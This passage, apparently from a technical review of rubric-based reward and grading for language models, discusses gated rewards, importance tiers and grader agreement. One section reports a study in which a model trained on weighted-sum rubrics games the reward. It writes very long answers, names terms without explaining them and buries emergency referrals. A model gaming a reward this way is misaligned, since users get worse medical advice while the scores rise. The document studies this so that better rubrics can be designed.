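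### Turning essential items into a gate

A weighted sum treats an essential item as valuable but not as necessary. Yu and colleagues make it necessary by adding a gate, a rule that reduces the whole reward to zero if the response fails an essential item. Their reward is

$$\tilde{r} = m_{\text{content}} \cdot m_{\text{format}} \cdot \sum_{k} w_k s_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the response's score on item $k$, from 0 to 1, and $w_k$ is the item's weight, from 1 to 3. The content gate, $m_{\text{content}}$, is 0 if the response scores below 0.5 on any essential item, or if it scores at least 0.5 but less than 1 on two or more of them. Otherwise it is 1. The format gate, $m_{\text{format}}$, is 0 if the response gets stuck repeating itself or mixes languages. Additional items affect the reward only when both gates equal 1.

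Under this rule, the score for the response that recommends 390 mEq drops from 0.81 to 0. But the response that recommends 150 mEq without showing the formula also scores 0, because the formula item is essential too.

A mislabelled item therefore distorts the score much more under a gate than under a weighted sum. Suppose the author decides that the formula should have been optional. With a weighted sum, correcting the label raises the second response's score from 0.68 to 3.6/4.6, or 0.78. With a gate, it raises the score from 0 to 0.78. The same applies when the standard itself is disputed. If a physician could reasonably recommend 390 mEq, the weighted sum scores that answer too low, and the gate scores it 0.

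Grading errors also lower scores more under a gate. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5% of the essential items that a response meets. With a weighted sum, a flawless response loses 5% of its essential points on average. With a gate, if errors are independent, it scores zero about 10% of the time when the rubric has two essential items and about 23% of the time when it has five. The medical rubrics by Gunjal and colleagues average 2.4 essential items.

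Yu and colleagues trained their judge specifically for this work. It graded 95.0% of test items correctly, but it graded every item correctly in only 87.3% of responses. Several larger models, rather than people, provided the reference verdicts.

Partial scores create another complication because Yu and colleagues rescale them within each group of responses to the same prompt before applying the gate. Suppose an essential item scores how closely a response transcribes some text, the passing threshold is below 0.90, and the group's scores range from 0.90 to 0.99. The rescaling turns 0.90 into 0.5, which counts as only partly meeting the item. If every response had scored 0.90, all would have received full credit. A response rescaled to 0.5 on two essential items would get zero because other responses were slightly better.

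As a safeguard, when a reliable reference answer is available, Yu and colleagues tell the model that writes the rubric to confirm that this answer meets every essential item. If the answer fails an item, that item is wrong or unnecessary. This check catches items that contradict the reference, but not items that are too narrow. For example, the bicarbonate reference meets both essential items, so the check would not reveal that another good answer might omit the formula.

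*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a gate to pitfalls instead. It uses the same four tiers as Gunjal and colleagues for questions about images, but a confirmed pitfall violation cancels the credit for both the final answer and the positive items. This suits a case where one invented detail makes the whole answer misleading, but it also makes the wording of pitfalls critical. If a grader took the bicarbonate pitfall literally, a response that gave the proper warning could lose all its credit, whereas a weighted sum would take away only 0.9 of its 5.3 points.

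A gate makes sense when a response that fails the item is useless or dangerous, the standard is undisputed, and graders can check the item reliably. If a user asks when the last train leaves, a response with the wrong time fails, even if it describes the station well. A weighted sum is safer when good answers can take different approaches, or when a language model assigned the tiers and nobody reviewed them.

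In training, a gate can also remove the score differences that a model learns from. Gunjal et al. and Yu et al. both use GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every response fails an essential item, they all score zero, and the model can't learn which came closest.

No published comparison isolates the effect of this gate. Yu and colleagues compared their full method with training that rewarded only the final answer, using three sets of training data. With the full method, average scores over 15 benchmarks rose from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. But the full method also added rubrics, rescaling and a specially trained judge, so the gate's share of these gains is unknown. They also removed components one at a time, but only in experiments on the judge.

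### Training with and without tiers

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether their tiers help a model learn. OpenAI's o3-mini used reference answers to write rubrics for about 3,500 HealthBench conversations. The researchers used these rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which wrote 16 responses to each prompt for GPT-4o mini to judge. They repeated the training with parts of the rubrics removed, and tested each version of the model on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations.

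| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| All items, with tier labels | 37.2% |
| All items, without tier labels | 38.8% |
| All items except pitfalls | 37.2% |
| Essential items only | 34.9% |

The model trained without tier labels did best, but the difference of 1.6 points is too small to show that labels are harmful. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, and its two results for what appears to be the same training with full rubrics differ by almost as much. It reports 35.9% elsewhere, 1.3 points below the figure in the table.

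A rough calculation supports this. If scores on single conversations had a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over 1,000 of them would have a standard error of about 0.95 points. Testing every model on the same conversations makes comparisons more precise than this figure implies, but differences between training runs add uncertainty.

Using only essential items had the largest effect, a drop of 2.3 points. This may be because the lower tiers contained useful information. It may also be because HealthBench rewards many separate details, and a model that received no reward for optional details in training would probably leave more of them out.

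Removing the pitfalls made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a language model may be bad at predicting which mistakes another model will make, so the pitfalls it writes are too vague to penalize real errors. Pitfalls that experts write after reading actual responses might work better. The result for tier labels is also limited to the labels o3-mini chose, and physicians might have chosen more useful ones.

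Reference answers seem to matter more than tiers. In a related test, a model trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9%, and one trained on rubrics written without them scored 32.0%. The 3.9-point gap is more than twice the difference between training with and without tier labels.

### When easy items make up for a critical one

With a weighted sum, a response can make up for missing a critical item by meeting several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used such a score to train Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on medical rubrics, then graded its responses with two sets of HealthBench items. The first set measures coverage and contains items specific to each conversation. The second measures appropriateness and contains items that physicians had agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training. One of these items tests whether the response states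 an emergency referral clearly.

Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The responses also became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' items for that conversation. One of those items requires that the response not bury the referral in a long text.

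Judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose them in 66% of the pairs where its preference was consistent, and GPT-5.6-luna chose them in 94%.

The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and graded them again. Naming a specific item, such as a drug or a test, without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A response could therefore earn a higher reward by dropping the key advice and naming an item like these.

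This is a risk with items that only require a mention. They appeal to rubric authors because they are easy to check, but an answer can easily satisfy them without giving useful advice. An item can be easy to check without being this easy to satisfy. Many of the science items in the same study required a derivation, and naming a term left the reward unchanged for 195 of 300 science answers.

Giving critical items more weight did not solve the problem. The researchers tripled the weights of critical items, removed the credit for formatting and duplicate items, and made needless tests count against a response. Appropriateness was still only 25.3. Changing how the same items combined worked better:

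| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same items in groups, with credit only for a complete group | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating based on the same items | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with added conditions for failure | 36.8 | 35.0 |

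Grouping works like a set of small gates. A response earns a group's points only if it meets every item in the group, but failing one group doesn't affect the others. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a response meets item $i$. With a weighted sum, the expected reward rises with $p_i$ at the rate

$$\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

regardless of the other items. If item $i$ belongs to a group $G$ with total weight $W_G$, and the model meets each item independently, the rate becomes

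$$\frac{W_G}{\sum_j w_j} \prod_{j \in G,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

Suppose a group contains two items of weight 1, in a rubric with a total weight of 10. The model gives a clear emergency referral 20% of the time and mentions drinking fluids 90% of the time. With a weighted sum, improving either item raises the score at a rate of 0.1. In the group, the rate is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, for the mention of fluids and 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18, for the referral. Improving the referral now raises the score more, although the two items have the same weight.

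Groups that are too large have the same problem as gates. When the researchers merged each rubric into a single pass-or-fail item, all the responses in about two thirds of the sets received the same reward, so the model could learn nothing from those sets. Appropriateness was 36.9, about the same as with several rewritten groups, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5.

The single overall rating did almost as well as the rewritten groups and needed no changes to the items. This fits the main experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, in which an overall rating also produced better results than a weighted sum.

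None of these methods restored appropriateness to the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers think this is partly because the reward still adds up across groups, so a response can still raise its reward by including extra material. The appropriateness scores also depend on a language model's judgments. The model's agreement with physicians was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly below the 0.65 among physicians themselves.

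The effect also varied by subject. Training with a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not explain the increase for writing. Whoever writes a rubric can test it by deleting the most important sentence from a good response, adding a few relevant terms and grading the response again. If the score rises, the weights or the way they combine need to change before anyone trains a model on the rubric.

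## Testing whether the labels predict agreement

A checking label is useful only if it passes two tests. First, independent labellers should give an item the same label, since otherwise the label depends on who assigned it. Second, graders should agree with each other more often, and be right more often, on items labelled objective than on items labelled subjective. Quality axes and importance tiers must pass the same tests if readers use them to decide which verdicts to trust.

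### Do labellers agree with each other?

In most data sets, the person who writes an item also labels it. Subject experts wrote and tagged the tutoring items for Srinivasa and colleagues, though a language model added the tags for tutoring skills. Wang and colleagues' experts refined each task, wrote its items and chose all the labels. In *PRBench*, the item's writer also chooses its importance band. None of these projects reports how often a second person, working independently, would choose the same label.

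The 93.9% agreement in *PRBench* measures whether experts accepted the items, not whether they would have labelled them the same way. A lawyer could agree that a response should warn about a filing deadline, yet label the item procedural correctness when its writer had chosen practical utility.

The closest thing to a real test used language models as labellers. Borgohain and Mariathas had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro classify each of the 74 requirements in 30 distinct HealthBench item texts as factual, procedural or normative (calling for a value judgment). The models' labels matched 80% of the time, but chance alone would have produced 65%, because all three models labelled most requirements normative. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was therefore (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.43.

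Much of the disagreement was over the threshold for calling a requirement normative. Claude labelled 91.2% of the requirements normative and Gemini 70.6%, so about a fifth of them would change category if a researcher switched models. People may agree with each other somewhat more than the models did. The experts who worked with Qi and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.59 when they marked whole rubrics as subjective, but they were looking for faults, not labelling single items.

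Unreliable labels also make the second test harder to pass. Suppose a data set has equal numbers of truly subjective and truly objective items, and graders disagree on 30% of the subjective items and 10% of the objective ones. If the labeller mislabels a fifth of each kind, the items labelled subjective will show 26% disagreement and those labelled objective 14%. The measured difference will be 12 points, although the real one is 20. A weak result on the second test can therefore mean that the distinction is unimportant or that the labeller applied it badly.

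### Data that could settle the question

Three data sets include a label for each item and verdicts from more than one expert, but the published results do not combine the two.

| Source | Labels on each item | Grading by several experts | Agreement between experts | Reported by label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasa and colleagues | Objective or subjective, explicit or implicit, dimension | 2,475 items, three experts each | 0.75 | No |
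| *PRBench* | Category, importance band | 101 tasks, two responses each, two experts | Kappa 0.589 | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Objective or subjective, explicit or implicit, priority | 402 items, two or three experts each | Kappa 0.715 | No |

The tutoring data are the most promising. Srinivasa and colleagues had three experts from a pool of 69 rate each item in 250 conversations, then compared each expert's ratings with those of the other two and found an average agreement of 0.75. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the experts slightly more often, at 0.78. On 1,900 of the items, selected by weight, the judge's F1 score against the experts' majority verdict was 0.82, and the best single expert's was 0.91.

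These results support using the judge for the benchmark as a whole. They don't show whether it can grade empathy, because most tutoring items are objective and largely determine the average. For example, if 85% of the items were objective and experts agreed on 78% of those, an overall agreement of 0.75 would mean they agreed on only 58% of the subjective items. Anyone with the individual ratings and the tags could check agreement on the subjective items in an afternoon.

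*PRBench*'s expert graders had a kappa of 0.589 with each other, and two of the three model judges did about as well, at 0.603 and 0.605. Here too, nobody has published these figures separately for legal accuracy and practical utility, or for critical and minor items. The sample from Wang and colleagues is less suitable because the experts disagreed on only 65 items, and dividing those by label would leave very few in some groups.

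### Agreement by importance tier

Rao and Callison-Burch reported agreement by label, where the labels were importance tiers. They used ResearcherBench, a benchmark of 65 questions about AI research with 931 rubric items that AI researchers wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each graded reports from three research systems on every item, which gives 2,793 pairs of verdicts. The expected agreement in the table is calculated from observed agreement and kappa, using $p_e = (p_o - \kappa)/(1 - \kappa)$.

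| Tier | Pairs of verdicts | Raw agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice to have | 990 | 74.2% | 51% | 0.477 |
| Supporting | 1,422 | 80.9% | 56% | 0.566 |
| Core | 381 | 80.8% | 59% | 0.532 |

Kappa was lower for core items than for supporting ones, but the judges' raw agreement was almost identical. Verdicts on core items were more lopsided, which raised chance agreement and so lowered kappa. A reader who saw only the kappas might conclude that the most important items were harder to grade than the middle tier, but the raw agreement doesn't support that conclusion.

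Raw agreement can be misleading when chance agreement differs between groups of items. On reports by Gemini DeepResearch, the judges' raw agreement was higher for core items (77.2%) than for nice-to-have items (73.0%). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower for core items (0.314 against 0.417) because their chance agreement was higher (about 67% against 54%).

The lower agreement on nice-to-have items is probably real. Raw agreement on them is 6.7 points lower than on the supporting items. If every pair of verdicts were independent, the standard error of that gap would be about 1.7 points. But the three reports share the same items, so a cautious estimate counts each item only once, which raises the standard error to about 3 points. The gap is still more than twice that. The study did not compare similar items in different tiers, so the cause could be importance, style or vaguer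 wording.

The judges also differed in strictness. In 452 of their 600 disagreements, Gemini 3 Flash marked the item as met and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Many of these disagreements may therefore be about how much evidence is enough to pass, and a clearer threshold in the item might remove some of them.

### Agreement by type of wording

Rao and Callison-Burch also sorted the same items by keywords in their text. The groups overlap, so one item can appear in several rows.

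| Keyword group | Pairs of verdicts | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 30 | 36.7% |
| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| Mention | 1,107 | 21.5% |
| Explanation | 2,061 | 21.1% |
| Comparison | 597 | 19.8% |
| Enumeration | 27 | 14.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |
| All items | 2,793 | 21.5% |

Most people would expect the result for critical analysis, since these items concern strengths, limitations or the quality of an assessment. The quantitative result is more surprising because most labellers would call a numerical threshold objective. But it comes from 11 disagreements on ten items, each graded on three reports, and the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 55% even if the verdicts are treated as independent. The enumeration figure comes from four disagreements on nine items, with an interval from about 6% to 33%, so these two groups are too small to rank.

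Keywords are also a crude way to label items. The explanation group contains almost three quarters of all the verdicts, so it can't differ much from the overall average. An item that asks a report to "explain the limitations of three methods" could match the explanation and critical analysis groups, and perhaps enumeration. Keyword matching also doesn't show whether the item names the three methods, which probably matters more to a grader than the keywords do. Rao and Callison-Burch treat the analysis as descriptive and don't claim that rewording the items would improve agreement.

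A second problem is that both judges are language models, which can agree and both be wrong. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) suggests that this happens more often on subjective items. In its eight examples, people and models agreed closely on the four objective ones. On the four subjective ones, which include health questions, models tended to overlook whether the user could afford or obtain the recommended care, and whether they needed reassurance. Two models that overlook the same things would agree on such items, so a test that used only models could make subjective items look easier to judge than they are. Eight examples are too few to measure how often this happens.

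### Comparing factual accuracy with naturalness

Rao and Callison-Burch built CHARM-100 to study different kinds of criteria side by side. It contains 100 chatbot conversations written by a language model, each with reference labels for the same six criteria. Factual accuracy is a yes-or-no criterion. Satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity have ordered levels, and response length has three categories: too brief, too verbose and just right. Some responses are deliberately accurate but robotic, or natural but wrong, so a judge can't succeed by relying on one overall impression.

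Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference on factual accuracy in 87% of the conversations, with a kappa of 0.642. For naturalness, it chose the exact level in only 58%, but kappa was higher, at 0.719. The factual accuracy figure is an ordinary kappa, while the naturalness figure is quadratic-weighted, so the penalty for an error grows with the square of its distance. On the four-level scale, an error of one level counts only a ninth as much as an error of three. Because the two kappas measure different things, the higher one does not mean that naturalness is easier to judge.

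The published counts for naturalness make it possible to calculate the other versions:

| Criterion and method | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy, yes or no | 87% | 0.64 |
| Naturalness, four levels, quadratic weights | 58% | 0.72 |
| Naturalness, four levels, ordinary kappa | 58% | 0.40 |
| Naturalness, top two levels against bottom two | 86% | 0.67 |

Agreement on naturalness appears either higher or much lower than agreement on factual accuracy, depending on the method. When both are yes-or-no questions, agreement is about equal. This is evidence that factual criteria aren't always easier, but it comes from one judge, 100 synthetic conversations and a cutoff that wasn't chosen in advance.

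The factual criterion in CHARM-100 also differs from most factual rubric items because it covers the accuracy of the whole response and gives the judge no list of facts. It is therefore closer to "States the correct capital of Canada" than to the item that names Ottawa. The judge accepted 11 of the 28 responses that contained factual errors. In a second round of labelling on half the conversations, disagreements about accuracy were often about whether an omission counted as a factual gap. A self-contained item, which includes the facts needed for grading, would settle both problems.

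A topic can sound easy to measure and still require judgment. A program can count the words in a response, but the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had to decide how many the question needed. It recognized 14 of the 20 responses labelled too brief but only 2 of the 14 labelled too verbose.

By contrast, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that all its directly comparable judges agreed most closely with human ratings on verbosity. The ratings came from HelpSteer2, a data set of responses scored on several qualities. In HelpSteer2, verbosity means the amount of detail in a response, which a judge can see without deciding whether that amount is appropriate.

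A comparison of style criteria supports the same conclusion. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three people graded 100 pairs of responses, with an average kappa of 0.619 across all items. Their agreement was weak on criteria that required them to judge whether the register was appropriate. Agreement was less of a problem on a criterion that gave them an explicit persona description to compare the response with. All of these criteria concern how a response suits a person, so a label based on subject matter would probably group them together.

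### Different agreement under the same label

Agreement can vary widely even when every item in a rubric would be labelled objective. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on RiceChem, a set of students' answers to four university chemistry questions that teaching staff had already graded on 27 yes-or-no items. All the items concern scientific content. The table shows four of them, each tested on about 30 answers after the model had seen five graded examples.

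| The student's answer... | Judge's accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the fifth electron feels a higher core charge | 96.9% | 0.93 |
| Says that elements combine to form compounds | 93.1% | 0.00 |
| Says that whole numbers imply indivisible units | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Partially explains how potential energy relates to ionization energy | 15.6% | −0.39 |

The second item has a kappa of zero because nearly every student met it. If a judge marks all 29 answers as met and the staff marked 27 of them as met, they agree 93.1% of the time, which is what chance predicts for a judge that always gives the same verdict. The data don't show whether the judge could recognize an answer that fails the item. A test with more failing answers would be more useful.

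On the last item, the judge often gave credit for a partial explanation when the staff had not. One likely reason is that the rubric has a separate item, worth twice as much, for a full explanation. The staff apparently awarded only one of the two, but a judge that reads the partial item by itself could reasonably award it for a full explanation too. Adding "but not fully" to the item would probably help more than changing its label.

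Agreement on the same criterion can also change from task to task. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) measured graders' agreement on students' answers to four economics tasks, using Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle several graders and numerical scores. On a task about nudging, agreement was extremely low for the criterion about the conclusion, though the other two criteria in its "formal" group had the highest agreement. On the other three tasks, agreement on the conclusion criterion was no lower than on the rest. Testing a label on a single task could therefore give a misleading result.

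### Cultural and linguistic tasks in Arabic

Abdoli and colleagues compared model judges with native speakers on 103 prompts in Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. They labelled 53 prompts cultural (for example, those about customs or local names) and 50 linguistic. Three models answered the prompts, and native speakers graded 302 of the responses. Five models then graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but no model graded a response from a model made by its own company.

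The researchers measured each judge's mean absolute deviation, the average distance between its score and the expert's, in percentage points. All five judges deviated more on the cultural tasks.

| Judge | Difference | Linguistic | Cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 4.78 | 10.59 | 15.37 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.00 | 8.20 | 12.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.84 | 9.20 | 12.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.60 | 10.04 | 12.64 |
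| Qwen Plus | 1.83 | 11.50 | 13.33 |

Abdoli and colleagues attribute the difference to implicit cultural items, which require a native speaker's sense of what is authentic. Linguistic items more often concern a particular word form or construction. This explanation is plausible, and the difference has the same direction for all five judges, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one model. But the judges graded largely the same responses, so their results aren't independent. The comparison also uses labels for whole prompts. Each item is tagged for objectivity and explicitness, but the researchers leave the comparison of explicit with implicit items to future work.

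The difference could also come from how the rubrics turn verdicts into scores. The score is the points earned divided by the total positive weight, and most rubrics contain heavy penalties. Missing a 5-point penalty changes a judge's score by 10 percentage points in a rubric with 50 positive points, and by 20 in one with 25. If cultural rubrics have larger penalties relative to their positive points, judges' scores will deviate more on them even if the judges get just as many items right.

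The penalties also affect the comparison because, as with the Iraqi banknote rubric, an expert wrote the pitfall items after reading a response, and only for errors it contained. The expert's verdict on these items is therefore always "error present", so a judge can disagree only by being more lenient. Four of the five judges did score responses higher than the experts on average, by 2.01 to 6.56 points.

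Only one human expert graded each response, so the study can't show how much of a judge's deviation is error and how much is ordinary disagreement among Iraqis or Egyptians. That disagreement might be greater for customs than for grammar. The Egyptian experts were more lenient than the Iraqi experts, but this is unlikely to explain the result, because the Iraqi experts graded a slightly larger share of the linguistic prompts.

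Which model wrote the response mattered about as much as the kind of task. The judges' average deviation was 10.05 points for responses by Muse Spark and 12.77 for those by Grok 4.3. Muse Spark made explicit mistakes that the judges could easily spot. The difficulty of grading an item can therefore depend on which model's answer is being graded.

### Why physicians disagree in HealthBench

HealthBench provides the largest test with human graders. To check its model judge, OpenAI had physicians decide whether responses met 34 standard items that apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, each a combination of a prompt, a response and an item. Nearly all cases had two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511.

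The first analysis asks what determines whether a verdict is "met". It uses the model

$$y = \mu + a_{\text{physician}} + b_{\text{item}} + e$$

where $y$ is 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", $\mu$ is the average, $a$ is how lenient the physician is, $b$ is how easily responses meet the item, and $e$ is everything else. The physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variance and the item for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% includes disagreement, but it also includes real differences between responses, since some responses meet an item and others don't. It would be wrong to read it as the share of verdicts that physicians dispute.

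In a second analysis, the outcome is whether the physicians split on a case. The identity of the item explains between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variance, depending on the method. Any label attached to an item, such as its axis, stays the same whenever the item appears, so it can't explain more than the item's identity does. At most about 7% of the variation in disagreement could therefore be due to accuracy, communication or any other property of the item alone.

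A small share of variance can still reflect useful differences between items when the outcome is yes or no. The model's average rate of disagreement is 22.7%, which gives a variance of 0.227 × 0.773, or about 0.175. If items account for 3.9% of this, the standard deviation of their disagreement rates is about 8 percentage points. An item one standard deviation below the average would have a rate of about 14%, and one above it a rate of about 31%. A developer would want to know which items had the higher rates, even though most individual disagreements would remain unpredictable.

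Adding HealthBench's own labels to the first model barely changed the unexplained variation, which Borgohain and Mariathas take as evidence that the labels don't explain disagreement. But because each item's label is fixed, the labels can only account for differences between items. The share of variance from those differences did fall, from 15.8% to 10.5%. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether physicians disagree more on communication than on accuracy.

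Their simpler comparison, which groups the cases by subject, is more informative. Disagreement ranged from 19.2% for hedging to 30.0% for context seeking, with emergency referrals at 25.8%. Physicians disagreed more about emergency referrals than about hedging, even though referral sounds like a factual requirement and hedging like a matter of judgment. The paper does not give rates for the five axes.

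The factual, procedural and normative labels predicted disagreement only weakly. When the share of normative requirements in an item rose by one standard deviation, the odds of disagreement rose by about 22%. For a case with average disagreement, that is an increase from 22.5% to about 26%. The whole model, which also included item and response length, explained only 1.2% of the variation. Across the 34 items, the correlation between normative language and disagreement was 0.31, which could be due to chance (p = 0.073). The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, since the three models that assigned the labels often disagreed with each other.

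Missing information mattered more than value judgments. For part of the data, another group of physicians had already classified the uncertainty in each prompt:

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medicine has no settled answer | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the prompt lacked context or was ambiguous as when there was no uncertainty. Unsettled medical questions made no measurable difference, perhaps because physicians can agree that the evidence is unclear and that a response should admit it. If a user doesn't mention their age or other medication, each physician may imagine a different patient and grade the response accordingly. In a separate set of tags, disagreement was also higher for prompts with too little context (35.3%) than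 for those with enough (25.8%).

The comparison uses different items for complete and incomplete prompts, so some of the difference may come from the items themselves. The categories also explain only 3.4% of the variation. Still, the results suggest that a rubric author could learn more by recording whether the prompt gives graders enough information than by labelling items "objective" or "subjective".

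Disagreement also depends on how close the response is to the pass mark. When physicians almost all passed a response, they disagreed on 1.9% of cases, compared with 38.5% for responses that passed less than half the time. This is partly circular, because the same verdicts define both quantities, but a smaller effect remained when Borgohain and Mariathas left out the verdict in question. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked at the same atypical breast biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so nobody knows how much inconsistency contributes to disagreement in HealthBench.

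### A small audit

Someone with a labelled rubric can run both tests on about 200 items. The design below uses two checking labels and two importance tiers, but the same steps work for quality axes.

1. Choose 50 items from each of the four combinations: objective and essential, objective and optional, subjective and essential, subjective and optional. Draw them from as many prompts as possible, because items from one prompt share its ambiguities.
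2. Hide the labels and have two people assign them again, using only the written definitions. Report their raw agreement and kappa, and compare their labels with the originals.
3. Pick two responses for each item, one from a strong model and one from a weaker one. This gives 400 cases. If nearly all responses pass an item, look for one that fails.
4. Have two people who did not write the items grade every case separately, without seeing the labels, tiers or each other's verdicts. At two minutes a verdict, the 800 verdicts take about 27 hours.
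5. Ask each grader to repeat 40 cases two weeks later. If they often contradict themselves, some of the disagreement between them is inconsistency and not a difference of opinion.
6. Have the graders settle their disagreements by discussion, and have a specialist check a sample of the cases on which they agreed. Then measure how often the model judge matches the final verdicts under each label.

The results should include raw agreement as well as kappa for each label, because a reliability coefficient can be low even when judges give similar marks. Lin found a coefficient of only 0.466 on exam questions with no published scoring guide, compared with at least 0.94 on the others. Yet the gap between the highest and lowest judge was no wider than on questions with detailed guides. The coefficient was low because the marks varied little from one answer to another.

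Each figure also needs a confidence interval. The simplest method is a bootstrap, which draws prompts at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, recalculates the difference in agreement between the labels, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Lin resampled whole questions because verdicts on the same question are not independent.

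With 200 cases per label and about 22% disagreement, the interval will extend at least 8 points on either side of the estimated difference. The audit can detect a gap of about 12 points but will probably miss a gap of 5. Detecting a 5-point gap reliably would take roughly 1,100 cases per label. The expert verdicts in *PRBench* probably cover about 3,500 cases, so reanalysing them could give a more precise answer about its categories than a new audit of this size.

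The comparison between labels should be made within each tier, because authors tend to make objective items essential and subjective ones optional. In this invented example, the label makes no difference at all:

| | Essential items | Optional items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 90% agreement on 80 items | 70% agreement on 20 items | 86% |
| Subjective | 90% agreement on 20 items | 70% agreement on 80 items | 74% |

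The last column shows a 12-point advantage for objective items, but only because more of them are essential. The equal groups in the audit prevent this distortion. In a reanalysis of existing data, the researcher can calculate the difference within each tier and then average the two differences.

Finally, the auditor should read every disputed case and note the cause: a missing answer in the item, missing context in the prompt, a borderline response, a careless mistake or a difference in taste. Items with different labels can have the same rate of disagreement for different reasons. Adding a missing figure to an item can settle a dispute, but rewording the item may not settle a difference in taste.
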